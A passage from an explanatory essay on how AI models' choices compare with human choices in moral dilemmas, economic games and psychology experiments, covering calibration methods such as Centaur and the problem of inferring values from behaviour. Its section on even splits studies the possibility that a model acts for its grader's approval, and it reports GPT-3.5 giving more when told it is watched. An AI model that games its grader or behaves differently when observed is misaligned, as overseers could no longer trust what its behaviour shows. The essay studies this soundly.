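| Years of life gained and hours of work after the transplant | Models gave them more weight |
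| Time on the waiting list and obesity | Models gave them less weight |
| Serious crimes | Models often refused to let anything else outweigh them |

The researchers also let the models flip a coin instead of choosing. People did so in almost every kind of case, but the models rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku flipped the coin more than the other models, though still much less than people. Replacing the coin flip option with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference overall.

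Hadi Hosseini, who led *Who Gets the Kidney?*, suggests that people may choose to flip a coin because they don't want to be responsible for the outcome. If so, an AI that avoids the coin may find the case as hard as people do but have a different attitude to responsibility.

### When the law is the standard

A judge has to apply the law even when most people would decide differently, so a difference from the public is not in itself a fault in an AI that advises judges. *Human Realignment* (Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim, 2025) tested such a use by asking three OpenAI models whether to intervene in 41 trolley problems and similar dilemmas. Intervening usually meant sacrificing some people to save more.

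On average, people intervened 52% of the time and the models 64%. The older GPT-3.5 lowered the models' average; GPT-4 intervened in 79% of its answers and o3-mini in 76%. The models also responded less to the details of a case. When people were 10 percentage points more likely to intervene in one dilemma than in another, the models were only about 3 points more likely. The exact size of these gaps is uncertain because some human answers came from a web game called Absurd Trolley Problems, whose players may have picked answers for fun.

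Legal systems disagree about such cases. Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the government shoot down a hijacked aircraft to save people in a building, ruling that human dignity forbids the state to weigh lives against one another. Some common-law courts have allowed more weighing. Engel and colleagues therefore gave the models instructions based on different legal principles and measured how often the models intervened.

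| Instruction | GPT-4 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No principle given | 79% | 76% |
| Never weigh lives against each other | 70% | 13% |
| Balance human dignity against the number of lives saved | 89% | 73% |
| Save as many lives as possible | 87% | 82% |

GPT-4 failed badly by the German standard, and it would have failed even if its choices had matched the public's. o3-mini followed the ban on weighing lives. Engel and colleagues fault it for hardly responding to the instruction to balance, but that criticism is weaker because the instruction doesn't specify what the right balance is. GPT-3.5 refused to answer in 69% of cases when told never to weigh lives and in 80% when told to balance.

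The published version of the paper (abstract in Roth's *Experimenting on the psychology of LLMs*, 2026) repeats the experiment with four models from different developers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to people, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite responded most to the instructions. A researcher simulating the public would prefer Claude. A court would care more about how well a model follows the legal principle it is given, so neither closeness to people nor general responsiveness to instructions would settle its choice.

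### A cluster near a rare human type

Researchers can also compare an AI's whole profile with people's. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, put 242 questions from the World Values Survey to 106 models, setting each question in 625 situations. They scored the answers on ten broad values, including benevolence, tradition, power and stimulation (a liking for novelty and excitement). They also scored about 95,000 people who had taken the survey on the same values, and sorted the respondents into five types.

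The rarest type, with about 10.5% of respondents, scored high on stimulation, power and self-direction. Of the 12 models the paper lists as closed-source, nine were closest to this type. Six of the nine were GPT models, so the nine are not independent cases. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were closest to another type, as were nine of the ten open-source models in the same table.

A model can be closer to one human type than to any other and still be far from it. Most of the models fell outside the human range. Of the 12 closed-source models, 11 had stimulation among their three highest values and none had power. They resemble the rare type mainly in valuing novelty, so it would be wrong to say they hold the values of that 10.5%.

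Zhang and colleagues suggest that training amplified the values that society endorses. If so, the clustering is roughly what developers intended when they trained models to behave in ways people approve of. But the survey shows the values respondents hold, not those they would approve of in an AI. If training for approval were the whole explanation, we might also expect the models to be near a type known for benevolence.

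Comparing base models with post-trained ones is a more direct test. In the three pairs that Zhang and colleagues show, post-training made a model's answers less varied and shifted their average. This suggests that post-training contributes to the clustering, but the direction of the shift differed between model families, which is evidence against every developer aiming for the same approved character. Zhang and colleagues also attribute the clustering to compression, which wouldn't require anyone to intend it. A model can't store everything in its training text, so it keeps general patterns and loses some of the variety.

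Whether the clustering is a loss depends on which values converge. Developers have good reason to want every model to care about the people it affects, but a less obvious reason to want every model to prefer novelty to tradition. Someone deciding whether to leave a family business would get advice with a slant they hadn't asked for and that perhaps no developer chose. The slant might also be hard to remove. In two small models, Zhang and colleagues could change most values with a prompt, but tradition hardly changed.

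### Greater generosity than the average person

Most chatbots in the dictator-game studies gave away about half the money, compared with 28% for people. The literature review by Engel and colleagues likewise describes GPT-4's social preferences as similar to people's but more extreme.

The best reason to correct this generosity is that an AI agent is usually giving away someone else's money. Suppose an AI is selling a car for an owner who would accept $8,000, and the buyer would pay up to $10,000. An AI that tends toward even splits might settle for $9,000 when a tougher negotiator could have got $9,600, costing the owner $600. Researchers who use an AI to simulate people would also need to correct it, because an AI that is more generous than people makes their predictions wrong.

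One argument against correcting the difference is that an AI dividing a bonus between two contractors who did the same work has no money of its own at stake, so it has no reason to favour either of them. Training it to give one of them 28% would copy the effect of self-interest into a task where nobody's self-interest should count.

The AI should therefore be less generous when it represents one side, but even then it shouldn't aim for 28%, the average gift in a laboratory game. That average is irrelevant to what the car's owner wants, which is the best price the AI can honestly get, or perhaps a discount for a friend.

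### Certainty where people are divided

The strongest reason to correct an AI that always gives the same answer to a contested question is the number of people it advises. If a million users ask about a dilemma that splits the public evenly, the AI pushes all of them the same way. Taubenfeld and colleagues raise this concern, and the agreement between models from different families makes it more serious.

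But making the AI's answers vary at random would be a poor remedy, because two patients in the same position could then get different decisions. Engel and colleagues cite the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's point that judges aren't allowed to settle hard cases by flipping a coin. Taubenfeld and colleagues don't recommend random advice either. They use the spread of human answers to find where models' answers converge, and say that the ideal behaviour when people disagree remains an open question.

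Consistent advice can also come from an uncertain adviser. An adviser who always recommends the option they think is more likely to be better will recommend A over B every time, whether they are 51% or 99% sure that A is better. To find out how sure the adviser is, researchers would have to ask for the probability that A is better and check whether it falls when the considerations are more evenly balanced.

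The fault to correct is therefore hiding a disagreement. An AI can avoid this without changing its recommendation by saying that people are divided and giving the main reasons on each side. The advice study can't show how often models do this unprompted, because the researchers told them to pick only one action. Refusing to answer can also show that a case is hard. Engel and colleagues see some merit in refusing when a human judge makes the final decision, but an adviser that refuses most of the time isn't much use.

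An AI that allocates kidneys has to choose who receives one, so it cannot only describe both sides. Doctors, patients and the public should argue about the rule beforehand, and once they have settled it, the AI should apply it consistently.

### Refusing a common human prejudice

Obesity affected people's choices more than the models' choices in the kidney studies, which might look like a prejudice that the models had avoided. In one contested case from Boerstler and colleagues, 72% of answers favoured a normal-weight patient who would gain five years of life over an obese patient who would gain ten. Participants saw each patient's expected years separately, so they did not need to infer them from weight.

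However, the patient of normal weight had also been waiting for seven years, while the obese patient had been waiting for three. People may have thought it was the turn of the patient who had waited longer. To show that weight itself affected the choice, researchers would need to present the same two patients again and change only their weights.

Suppose they did this and found that people do hold obesity against a patient. The best argument for making the AI follow them is that its developer has no authority to overrule the public on who should be saved. Some people may believe that patients bear some responsibility for their weight, or that obesity makes surgery riskier. Calling those views prejudice assumes that weight should not count, which is the point in dispute. Engel and colleagues make a similar complaint about GPT, which they compare to "an elitist ruler" imposing its views on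 the public.

A common bias can still be unfair. Many people may not know that a patient's weight affected their choices, and might reject its influence if they did. In that case, an AI trained to copy their choices would treat obese patients worse, against the wishes of the people it learned from. An AI would need to reproduce the bias only if it were meant to predict what people will do.

Researchers could tell which of these situations applies by showing participants how much weight affected their answers and asking whether it should have. If most say no, the AI's choices are closer to what participants approve of than their own choices were, and need no correction. If most say yes, even after learning the medical facts, the disagreement is moral, and neither the survey nor the developer's opinion is enough to settle it.

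The same check should apply to differences that make the AI look worse. Many of the models that gave obesity less weight than people did gave drinking more weight, and others might also call that a prejudice. People's preference for a 30-year-old over a 70-year-old could count as age discrimination, or as giving the younger patient a fair chance at a full life. A researcher who accepts the AI's differences from people only when they fit the researcher's own views is using those views as the standard, and should say so.

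## Calibrating an agent to human data

*Calibration to human data* means adjusting an AI until its choices resemble a human baseline. Researchers who use AI to simulate people often need to do this, because most chatbots make more generous and less varied choices than people do. They can change the prompt or the sampling settings, or train the model further on recorded human choices. Each method uses some human data for the adjustment, so researchers have to set other human data aside to check whether it worked.

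### Prompts, sampling settings and fine-tuning

Changing the prompt is the easiest method. The researcher writes several versions, perhaps with different personas, and keeps the one that brings the AI's choices closest to people's. The model stays the same, so a prompt can only bring out patterns the model already has. The best-scoring of many prompts will also tend to look better than it is. Suppose 20 prompts are equally good, but chance moves each one's measured distance from people by about 0.03 in either direction. On average, the best of the 20 will look almost 0.06 closer to people than it really is. A fair score therefore has to come from answers that weren't used to choose the prompt.

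Researchers usually adjust the sampling temperature, but one value may not suit every question. Suppose an AI chooses A 90% of the time on two questions, while people choose A 60% of the time on the first and 95% on the second. A temperature of about 5.4 would bring the AI down to 60% on both questions, so a researcher who used only the first would report a perfect match.

*Fine-tuning* means training a model further, in this case on recorded human choices. The training program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the model assigns a higher probability to each recorded choice. Fine-tuning can teach the model new patterns, but some of them may be quirks of the experiments that produced the data.

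Which data to hold back depends on what the researcher wants to claim.

| Claim about the calibrated AI | Human data to hold back |
|---|---|
| It predicts other people in the same experiment | All the choices of some participants |
| It predicts answers to new questions | Some of the questions, with everyone's answers to them |
| It predicts behaviour in new kinds of experiment | Whole experiments, and any others that closely resemble them |
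| It can simulate a person from start to finish | Complete human sessions, for comparison with sessions in which the AI sees only its own earlier choices |

Hullman and colleagues argue that prompting and fine-tuning cannot guarantee that an AI is free of systematic errors in a setting without human data. For studies that test a hypothesis, they prefer to leave the AI as it is and correct the estimate. Suppose researchers want to know the average gift in a new version of the dictator game. They ask 200 people, who give 28% on average, and an AI simulating the same 200 people gives 45%, which is 17 points too high. If the AI gives 47% when it simulates 10,000 more people from the same population, subtracting the 17 points gives a corrected estimate of 30%. This estimate is more precise than the average from the 200 people alone, provided the AI's errors don't vary too much from person to person.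 The method can't correct the AI's estimate for a version of the game that no people have played.

### Centaur

The most ambitious attempt at fine-tuning is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They wanted a single model that could predict behaviour in any psychology experiment that can be put into words. They assembled its training data, Psych-101, from 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments on subjects such as gambling, memory and learning. They wrote out each person's session as text, including the instructions, what the person saw and chose, and any feedback.

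The researchers started from Llama 3.1 70B, an older model from Meta. They left its 70 billion parameters unchanged and added small trainable "adapters" with only 0.15% as many parameters. Where a layer of the original model multiplies its input *X* by a matrix *W*, the new layer computes *XW* + α*XL*₁*L*₂. Training changes only *L*₁ and *L*₂, two narrow matrices, and α sets the size of their effect. The researchers trained the model only on the human choices, so that it would not also learn to write instructions. They went through the data once, because longer training led to overfitting, in which a model fits its training data better but new data worse.

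Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. To compute its score, the *negative log-likelihood*, they took the probability the model gave to each choice a person actually made, and averaged the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. Lower scores are better. Centaur scored 0.44 on new participants, the same as a model that gave every actual choice a probability of 64%. The table converts the other scores in the same way and also includes cognitive models, which are formulas that psychologists designed for particular tasks.

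| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| A familiar task with a new story (magic carpets instead of spaceships) | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| A gambling task with three options instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, which was absent from the training data | 19% | 15% | None available |

The number of possible answers differs between tests, so the figures are comparable only within a row. Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one of the familiar experiments. Its largest lead was in the task with three options, partly because the cognitive model did little better than the 33% expected from guessing. The researchers had fitted that model to a task with two options.

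In all these tests, Centaur's input included the person's earlier choices. Binz and colleagues also gave it only its own earlier choices, which is harder because errors can build up. In a game with two slot machines, it earned an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people. In another task, some people plan ahead while others repeat whatever earned a reward last time. Centaur's simulated players included both types and mixtures of the two.

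### Whether Centaur uses the instructions

A person's earlier choices can make the next one much easier to predict. Someone who has pressed the same key ten times in a row will probably press it again, whatever the experiment is about. Xie and Zhu argue in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (2025) that much of Centaur's advantage comes from such patterns. They found that Centaur beat cognitive models even when the text described no task, but did worse than those models on some other tasks when the text left out the earlier choices.

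In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) wrote three altered versions of the four tasks on which Centaur had predicted people best. One version removed the instructions, another kept only the choices, and the third replaced the instructions with an order to always output the letter J.

A model that obeyed an instruction to always answer J would fit the human choices badly. Given that instruction, Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the cognitive models did on all four tasks. It also did better than them on all four without any instructions, and on two when it could see only the choices. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical patterns.

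Liu and Ding measured how much probability Centaur assigned to people's actual choices. On every task, it did significantly worse with the altered text than with the original. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* made the result sound stronger than it was. It gave the instruction as "Please choose option A" and reported that Centaur kept choosing the correct answers.

The result is also hard to interpret because Centaur is designed to predict people's choices. The participants had never received the order to press J, and their earlier choices showed them pressing other keys. Anyone asked to predict the next keypress could reasonably conclude that the participant was ignoring the order. A fairer test would give the order to real people and check whether Centaur predicts that they will obey, especially on the first trial, when there are no earlier choices to go by. The reworded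 moral scenarios on which Centaur did poorly avoid this problem because people rated the new wording too.

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested more broadly which parts of the text such models use. They trained 14 smaller models on Psych-101 in much the same way as Centaur. For eight of them, they then removed information from the text in stages and measured how much of the improvement over guessing remained. Guessing among *k* options scores ln *k*, so the share that remains is (ln *k* − score with the altered text) / (ln *k* − original score). The table gives the average over 27 experiments.

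| What the models could read | Improvement over guessing that remained |
|---|---|
| The full text | 100% |
| Everything except the instructions | 84% |
| A list of the possible answers, the earlier choices, and vague phrases such as "a shape" or "some points" in place of what people saw and the feedback they got | −12% |
| Only the list of possible answers and the earlier choices | −26% |

Removing the instructions therefore lowered the models' scores only slightly, which agrees with Liu and Ding. But the models relied heavily on what people had seen and the feedback they had received, so earlier choices alone do not explain their accuracy. The negative figures may exaggerate this reliance. A model that lacked information could still score 0% by spreading its probability evenly. It scores below 0% only if it makes confident predictions that are wrong, and the altered text may have caused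 this partly by being so unlike the training data.

Oh and Gobet also found that success on familiar experiments is a poor guide to success on new ones. On familiar experiments, all 14 of their fine-tuned models beat the best model that had not been fine-tuned, but only three did so on 18 new experiments. With large enough adapters, a model with 0.6 billion parameters matched their copy of Centaur on familiar experiments, but the larger models were clearly better on new ones.

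*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Centaur's lead developer, reports that Centaur's fine-tuning improved its predictions on new tasks by an average of 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10). This is evidence against the charge that Centaur merely memorised its training experiments. The paper does not address the instruction test, and the improvement doesn't show that Centaur uses instructions, since habits such as repeating the last choice could also carry over to new tasks.

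Other critics object to treating prediction as explanation. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that Centaur lacks the basic limits of human cognition and behaves implausibly when researchers make simple changes to an experiment. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, sees Centaur as a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. For example, Centaur reproduces the human mixture on a task that separates planners from people who repeat what worked, but *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) points out that it has no explicit mechanism for planning.

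Centaur can still help researchers find explanations. Binz and colleagues used it to study how people choose between two products with ratings from four experts. An AI system had hypothesized that people follow the majority of experts and use the most reliable one only to break ties. Centaur predicted some choices that this rule missed, and in all of them people had sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. The researchers then changed the rule to a weighted average of the two considerations, and it fitted people's choices as well as Centaur did. Oh and Gobet similarly recommend using such models to estimate how predictable people are in a given experiment, and so how much a theory could still improve. They would trust those estimates only for the kinds of experiment in the training data.

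### Starting from a base model or a post-trained one

Before fine-tuning or writing prompts, a researcher has to choose a model to start from. The table breaks down Shapira and colleagues' comparison of base and post-trained models, adds their results on lotteries, and shows how often each type had the higher correlation with people's choices.

| What people were deciding | Base model closer | Post-trained model closer |
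|---|---|---|
| How to split a sum that shrinks each round | 75 | 4 |
| Whether to trust a seller's claims, over 20 rounds | 32 | 4 |
| Whether to accept a price | 25 | 1 |
| What to do in two simple games, each repeated 10 times | 81 | 13 |
| What to do in simple games played once | 14 | 57 |
| Which of two lotteries to take | 28 | 62 |

Base models did better in every kind of game with several rounds. Post-trained models did better on single decisions, by 4.1 to 1 in games played once and 2.2 to 1 on lotteries.

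Shapira and colleagues attribute this to what post-training rewards. In a standard mathematical description, post-training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(*r*/β), where *r* is the answer's reward and β sets how closely the model stays to the base model, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a player has been stingy for several rounds and now makes a slightly better offer. A base model predicts a 60% chance that the other player will accept it and a 40% chance that they will reject it out of resentment. If raters prefer forgiveness enough to triple the weight on accepting, the predicted chance of acceptance rises to 1.8 / (1.8 + 0.4), or 82%. The post-trained model will then underestimate how often people retaliate.

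When people make a single decision, they have no earlier moves to resent, and their choices are closer to what theory recommends. In the games played once, people's choices had a correlation of 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. The post-trained models' predictions were closer to the equilibrium than the base models' (0.41 against 0.28).

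This account also fits the results within the longer games. In the first round of bargaining, post-trained models won 61 comparisons to 32, but from the second round on, base models won 82 to 4. Post-training is therefore unlikely to have simply damaged the models' ability to predict people. But the account may be incomplete, because games played once are common in textbooks, as Shapira and colleagues acknowledge, and post-trained models may do well on them partly by recalling standard answers.

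The prompt format doesn't seem to explain the difference. The base models had received plain text, and the post-trained models had received the chat format they were trained on. But when Shapira and colleagues gave both types plain text, the base models still won 5.0 to 1. When both received the chat format, which the base models had never trained on, the base models won 5.3 to 1. Telling the models to predict a human, or to act selfishly or emotionally, didn't eliminate the difference either.

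Binz and colleagues (2026) found that post-training makes predictions worse across every area of psychology they examined. They used Psych-201, a successor to Psych-101 with 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people. The gap between base and post-trained models grew from 0.02 standard deviations in the Qwen2 family to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Their score penalises confident mistakes, while the correlation used for single decisions ignores how confident a model is overall, which may be partly why the two sets of results seem to conflict. Overconfidence isn't the only problem, because the post-trained models also picked the most likely human answer less accurately.

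Despite their advantage, base models often continue a prompt with something other than a permitted answer unless its format tightly constrains them. When Shapira and colleagues removed the fixed answer template from the end of the prompt, the probability of a permitted answer fell from about 90% to below 10%.

### Values, questionnaires and decision models

Researchers can also tell a model more about the person it should imitate, instead of fine-tuning it. In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) asked seven models to imagine being someone who greatly values one of ten things, such as power, tradition or benevolence. They combined the answers in proportion to how common each dominant value is among people. Up to 53% of people have no dominant value, and the model without a value prompt was the best substitute for them.

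This method reproduced how people's values relate to one another, such as the conflict between seeking power and caring for others. But the prompts and the values questionnaire both came from the same psychological theory, so a model could do well by repeating what was in the prompt. A harder test was whether each value went with the same behaviour as in people. The correlation with the human pattern averaged 0.78 across models for a charity game but only 0.39 for a questionnaire about helping others. Yehudai and colleagues make no claim about the models' internal states. A model shows that it can follow a description when it acts, on instruction, as someone who values power and a moment later as someone who values benevolence.

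In *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, Lee and Wang (2026) made it harder for a model to repeat its prompt by giving three models a real person's answers to one questionnaire and having them fill in a different one as that person. They did this for 40 people and 139 pairs of questionnaires, then checked whether answers to the two questionnaires were related in the same way as among 2,058 real people.

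Across the pairs, the simulated relationships had a correlation of 0.70 to 0.73 with the human ones. The models got the direction right for 83–87% of pairs but misjudged the strength by 0.19 to 0.32 on average, a large error when many of the human correlations were small. They were much worse at predicting individuals, with average correlations of 0.15 to 0.21. Giving one model the person's answers to 14 questionnaires raised this to 0.42. Lee and Wang didn't compare the models with a simple statistical formula, so it is unclear how much of this success requires a language model.

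A person's real answers seem to help more than background facts. Binz and colleagues added details such as age, nationality and education to their prompts, but this barely improved predictions of individuals. However, the prompts already included the person's earlier choices in the experiment, which may have provided most of the useful information.

A calibration may also stop working when the model changes. Lee and Wang tested three successive Llama releases on 14 pairs of questionnaires. The two older releases got the direction right for 13 pairs and the newest for 10. The sample is small, but the drop is a good reason to test again after every update.

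Decision models may need less calibration because they return a probability for every option. Saxena and colleagues compared ten decision models with eight language models on a household spending survey, economic games and a field experiment with job applicants. The four leading decision models came closer than the language models to the spread of human answers in all three, but they were worse at identifying the most common human answer in the games.

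In the field experiment, real applicants for a call-centre job chose between a standard schedule and an alternative such as working from home, at various rates of pay. As the pay gap changed, the share of applicants choosing each job changed gradually, as did the leading decision models' probabilities, but the language models switched abruptly from one job to the other. This difference matters because an employer using a language model to set wages might wrongly expect a small pay cut to have no effect, or to drive everyone away.

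A decision model's probability for an option may reflect its confidence that the option is best rather than the share of people who would choose it. Researchers have to check that the probabilities match those shares on new questions.

### Four pitfalls and their warning signs

An AI calibrated to human data can match people's answers to the test questions without matching how people choose more generally. Testing it against new participants is not enough to reveal this, because they answered the same questions as the people in the training data. Ding told Live Science that overfitting can go undetected when the training and test data contain the same shortcuts. The warning sign is a sharp drop in score on new experiments or reworded questions. On those tests, the calibrated model should also score higher than the model it started from and higher than a simple formula fitted to the same human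 data.

Adding random noise to imitate human diversity weakens the links between an agent's answers. Suppose people who give more also trust more, with a correlation of 0.5. If a researcher doubles the variance of both by adding independent noise, the correlation falls to 0.25. Noise can still improve a score. In the spending survey, most of the language models that Saxena and colleagues tested matched people less well than an even spread over the seven answers would have.

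Lee and Wang saw this kind of damage when they raised the temperature. For Llama 3.1, the average error in the links between questionnaires rose from 0.25 to 0.36, and the other two models also got worse. Giving Llama 3.1 a real person's answers worked better. On one questionnaire, it increased the variety of the model's answers from 1.24 to 2.01 bits, close to the human figure of 2.20. (The measure is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 2.32 if all five answers are equally common.) Added variety may be only noise if each question has the right spread but the relationships between answers get worse, or if a simulated person contradicts their own earlier answers more often than a real one does.

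Calibration can also give an agent unwanted human biases and grudges. Suppose a company trains a purchasing agent on how people bargain. A supplier who once overcharged the company now makes the best offer on the market, and the agent turns it down, as a resentful buyer might. If an agent gets worse at its job as it matches people more closely, it may have picked up such biases. Researchers can check for this by scoring job performance and similarity to people separately, and by testing whether the agent's choices change with details that should make no difference, such as a supplier's nationality or an old grievance.

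Even a careful calibration is not evidence that a model has human values. If a researcher adjusts a model until it gives away 28% in the dictator game, the match shows only that the adjustment worked. For example, a selfish prompt brought Llama 3.1 8B closer to the human average, but this does not show that the prompt gave the model human values. A claim about what an AI is like is suspect when the evidence for it uses the same data, or the same measure, as the calibration.

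### Simulating people and serving them

Suppose a government wants to know how many workers would join a pension scheme if they had to fill in a form. Many would put it off even though they want the pension, so in a good simulation, the simulated workers must put it off just as often. But a worker who asks an AI agent to handle their pension wants the form sent. An agent calibrated to human choices would fail to send it about as often as workers do, and would still get an excellent behavioural alignment score.

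Shapira and colleagues distinguish a model *of* human behaviour from a model *for* human use. A simulator should reproduce what people in a particular group do, including their mistakes and grudges, and is tested on how well it predicts choices it hasn't seen. An agent that serves people has a normative target, such as the client's informed wishes within the limits of the law and fairness to others. Human choices can be evidence of what the client wants, but copying them more closely is not the agent's goal.

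An agent that serves people may still need to predict what they will do. A negotiator has to judge whether the other side will walk away from a low offer, and a pension agent should know that its client tends to ignore reminders. A developer could use one model for these predictions and another to decide what to do. If one model does both, the developer should ask it separately what the client is likely to do and what it recommends. For the worker with the form, the model should predict "put it off" and recommend "send it today".

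## Inferring values from matching choices

A match that nobody trained or prompted an AI to produce is better evidence about its values than one that comes from calibration. The strength of this evidence depends on what else could have produced the match.

### The case for the inference

People infer one another's values from choices all the time, and they are often right. If a new neighbour returns your lost wallet and admits to scratching your car, you will probably trust them with your keys. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) uses mathematics to make a similar inference from people's choices in social games. It assumes a model of how people turn values into choices, works backwards from the choices to the values, and estimates how uncertain the answer is.

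The same reasoning seems to apply to an AI. If it has chosen as people do in hundreds of varied situations, a sensible first guess is that it will do so in the next one. That makes it easier to plan around than an AI whose choices follow no familiar pattern.

A broad comparison also reveals large departures from norms that nearly everyone shares. If an AI enjoyed other people's losses and had no reason to hide it, its choices would differ from most people's when it divided money or advised someone in trouble.

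A broad match is also unlikely to be luck. If people strongly favour one of two options on each of 20 unrelated questions, someone answering by coin toss would pick the popular option all 20 times about once in a million attempts.

Training offers another reason for optimism. Post-training rewards considerate answers, and if caring about people is an effective way to produce them, post-training may have produced an AI that cares. But it also rewards any other motive or habit that leads to the same answers, and a match with human choices doesn't rule those out.

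### Why choices alone don't reveal what an agent wants

An agent's choices depend on what it wants and how it turns those wants into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call these the reward function, *R*, and the planner, *p*. The planner maps the reward function to a policy, π = *p*(*R*), which specifies what the agent would do in every possible situation.

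"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that any reward function can explain any policy, given a suitable planner, meaning a rule that turns a reward function into a policy. A planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that policy is enough. The following four explanations all fit an agent that always gives half in the dictator game.

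| What the agent wants | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| Equal shares | It picks the option that best achieves what it wants |
| Unequal shares | It picks the option that worst achieves what it wants |
| Nothing | It follows a fixed list of choices |
| To do exactly what it does | It picks the option that best achieves what it wants |

The top two rows describe a perfect maximiser of *R* and a perfect minimiser of −*R*, which always choose alike. Watching the agent for longer wouldn't show which one it is, because the proof holds even for an observer who knows the whole policy.

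Preferring the simplest explanation, a rule known as Occam's razor, does little to narrow down the options. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward function and the planner. The maximiser and the minimiser are about equally simple because they differ by only two minus signs. The explanations that the agent wants nothing, or wants to do exactly what it does, are also simple, because each adds only a line or two to any program that reproduces the agent's choices.

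A sensible account of a person is probably longer, because it has to separate what they want from their mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to explain why this effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

They argue for this step but do not prove it, and it is open to doubt. If people's choices come from wants and mistakes, describing both might be the shortest way to reproduce the choices. The odd explanations, which build on that description, would then be slightly longer. Even so, the sensible explanation would be only a couple of minus signs shorter than its mirror image.

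Physicists can ignore the equivalent problem. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post about the result, describes a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. An engineer could use either theory to launch a satellite because both make the same predictions. But two theories of what a person wants can predict the same choices and still call for very different kinds of help. A comment on the post gives the example of someone who drinks coffee and has never tried heroin. On one theory, they would rather not drink coffee and do so by mistake, so a helpful AI would help them cut down. On another, they want heroin and fail to take it by mistake.

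Observation alone doesn't rule out the heroin theory, though nobody would take it seriously. We rule it out with a *normative assumption*, Armstrong and Mindermann's term for an assumption about what an agent is likely to want or what counts as a mistake. People share many of these assumptions. If a tourist with a map walks past a museum three times, we assume they want to go in and have misread the map, not that they are trying to avoid it.

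Armstrong and Mindermann were thinking about AI systems that try to learn what people want, but their proof applies to any agent with a policy, so it also applies when people try to learn what an AI wants. The normative assumptions are less safe to make about an AI, however. We understand other people partly by assuming that they are like us, and assuming the same of an AI would presuppose what the comparison is meant to test.

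Some assumptions about an AI are still reasonable. An AI that reliably writes working software is good at achieving goals, so it is unlikely to be a minimiser, which always gets the opposite of what it wants. But this skill doesn't make it less likely that the AI has different goals from people and is good at achieving them.

The minimiser, which wants unequal shares but always chooses equal ones, also matters less for safety than it may seem to, because it will keep dividing things equally unless someone improves its planning or builds another AI to pursue the same goal. Sometimes there may be no fact about which explanation is right. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) gives the example of someone who says they left their keycard at home. Whether they believe it is on the bed or just somewhere in the bedroom may make no difference to anything they do.

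*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a finite set of tests may be unable to single out one account of a language model's aims, because other accounts can agree with it on every tested case and differ elsewhere. Further tests can help only if the accounts predict different results for them.

### Three explanations of an even split

Suppose an AI gives half in every run of the dictator game. It may care about both players. It may be seeking the approval of its *grader*, the automated process that scores its answers in training. Or it may be copying familiar text, since many published texts describe the game and the even split. The table shows what we would expect under each explanation.

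| Situation | Cares about both players | Seeks the grader's approval | Copies familiar text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The standard game with $100 | Gives $50 | Gives $50 | Gives $50 |
| The AI has learned that its grader rewards keeping the money | Gives $50 | Keeps the money | Gives $50 |
| The other player needs $80 for medicine | Gives about $80 | Gives what it expects the grader to like | May still give $50 |
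| The AI divides computing time between two research teams | Considers what each team needs | Does what it expects the grader to like | Hard to predict |

Most comparisons with people use something like the standard game, where all three explanations predict the same choice.

Mei and colleagues tried to infer what GPT-4 was pursuing by fitting a formula to its choices in several games. The formula scores each outcome as *b* × own payoff + (1 − *b*) × partner's payoff. A player with *b* = 1 cares only about their own money, and one with *b* = 0 only about the partner's. For each value of *b*, the researchers calculated the best score a player could expect against human partners and how far GPT-4's choices fell short of it. The shortfall was smallest at *b* = 0.5, compared with 0.6 for people.

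Mei and colleagues say that GPT-4 acts "as if" it weights both payoffs equally. The estimate summarises its choices and may help to predict others, but it doesn't explain why GPT-4 gives half in the dictator game. With equal weights, every split of the $100 scores 50. Keeping it all scores 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0, and an even split scores 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 50. A dictator who kept everything would therefore fit the formula just as well. The formula is more informative in the public goods game, where giving raises the total payoff, and GPT-4 did give more than people there.

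The researchers point out this weakness and also try a formula that uses the square roots of the payoffs: (*b* × √own + (1 − *b*) × √partner)². With equal weights, an even split now scores 50 and keeping everything scores 25, so the formula favours sharing. This result depends on choosing a formula that rewards equality, and that choice is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

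The best value of *b* also changed between games. In the ultimatum game it was 1, which means complete selfishness, even though GPT-4 always offered half. People often reject low offers, so a generous offer can be more profitable, and GPT-4 earned more than people in that game. Its equal offers are therefore consistent with both fairness and selfishness.

Another of the researchers' results fits approval-seeking. When they told GPT-3.5 that a game host was watching, it gave significantly more in the dictator game. But being watched also affects how much people give, and many people do care about the other player.

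### Putting numbers on the evidence

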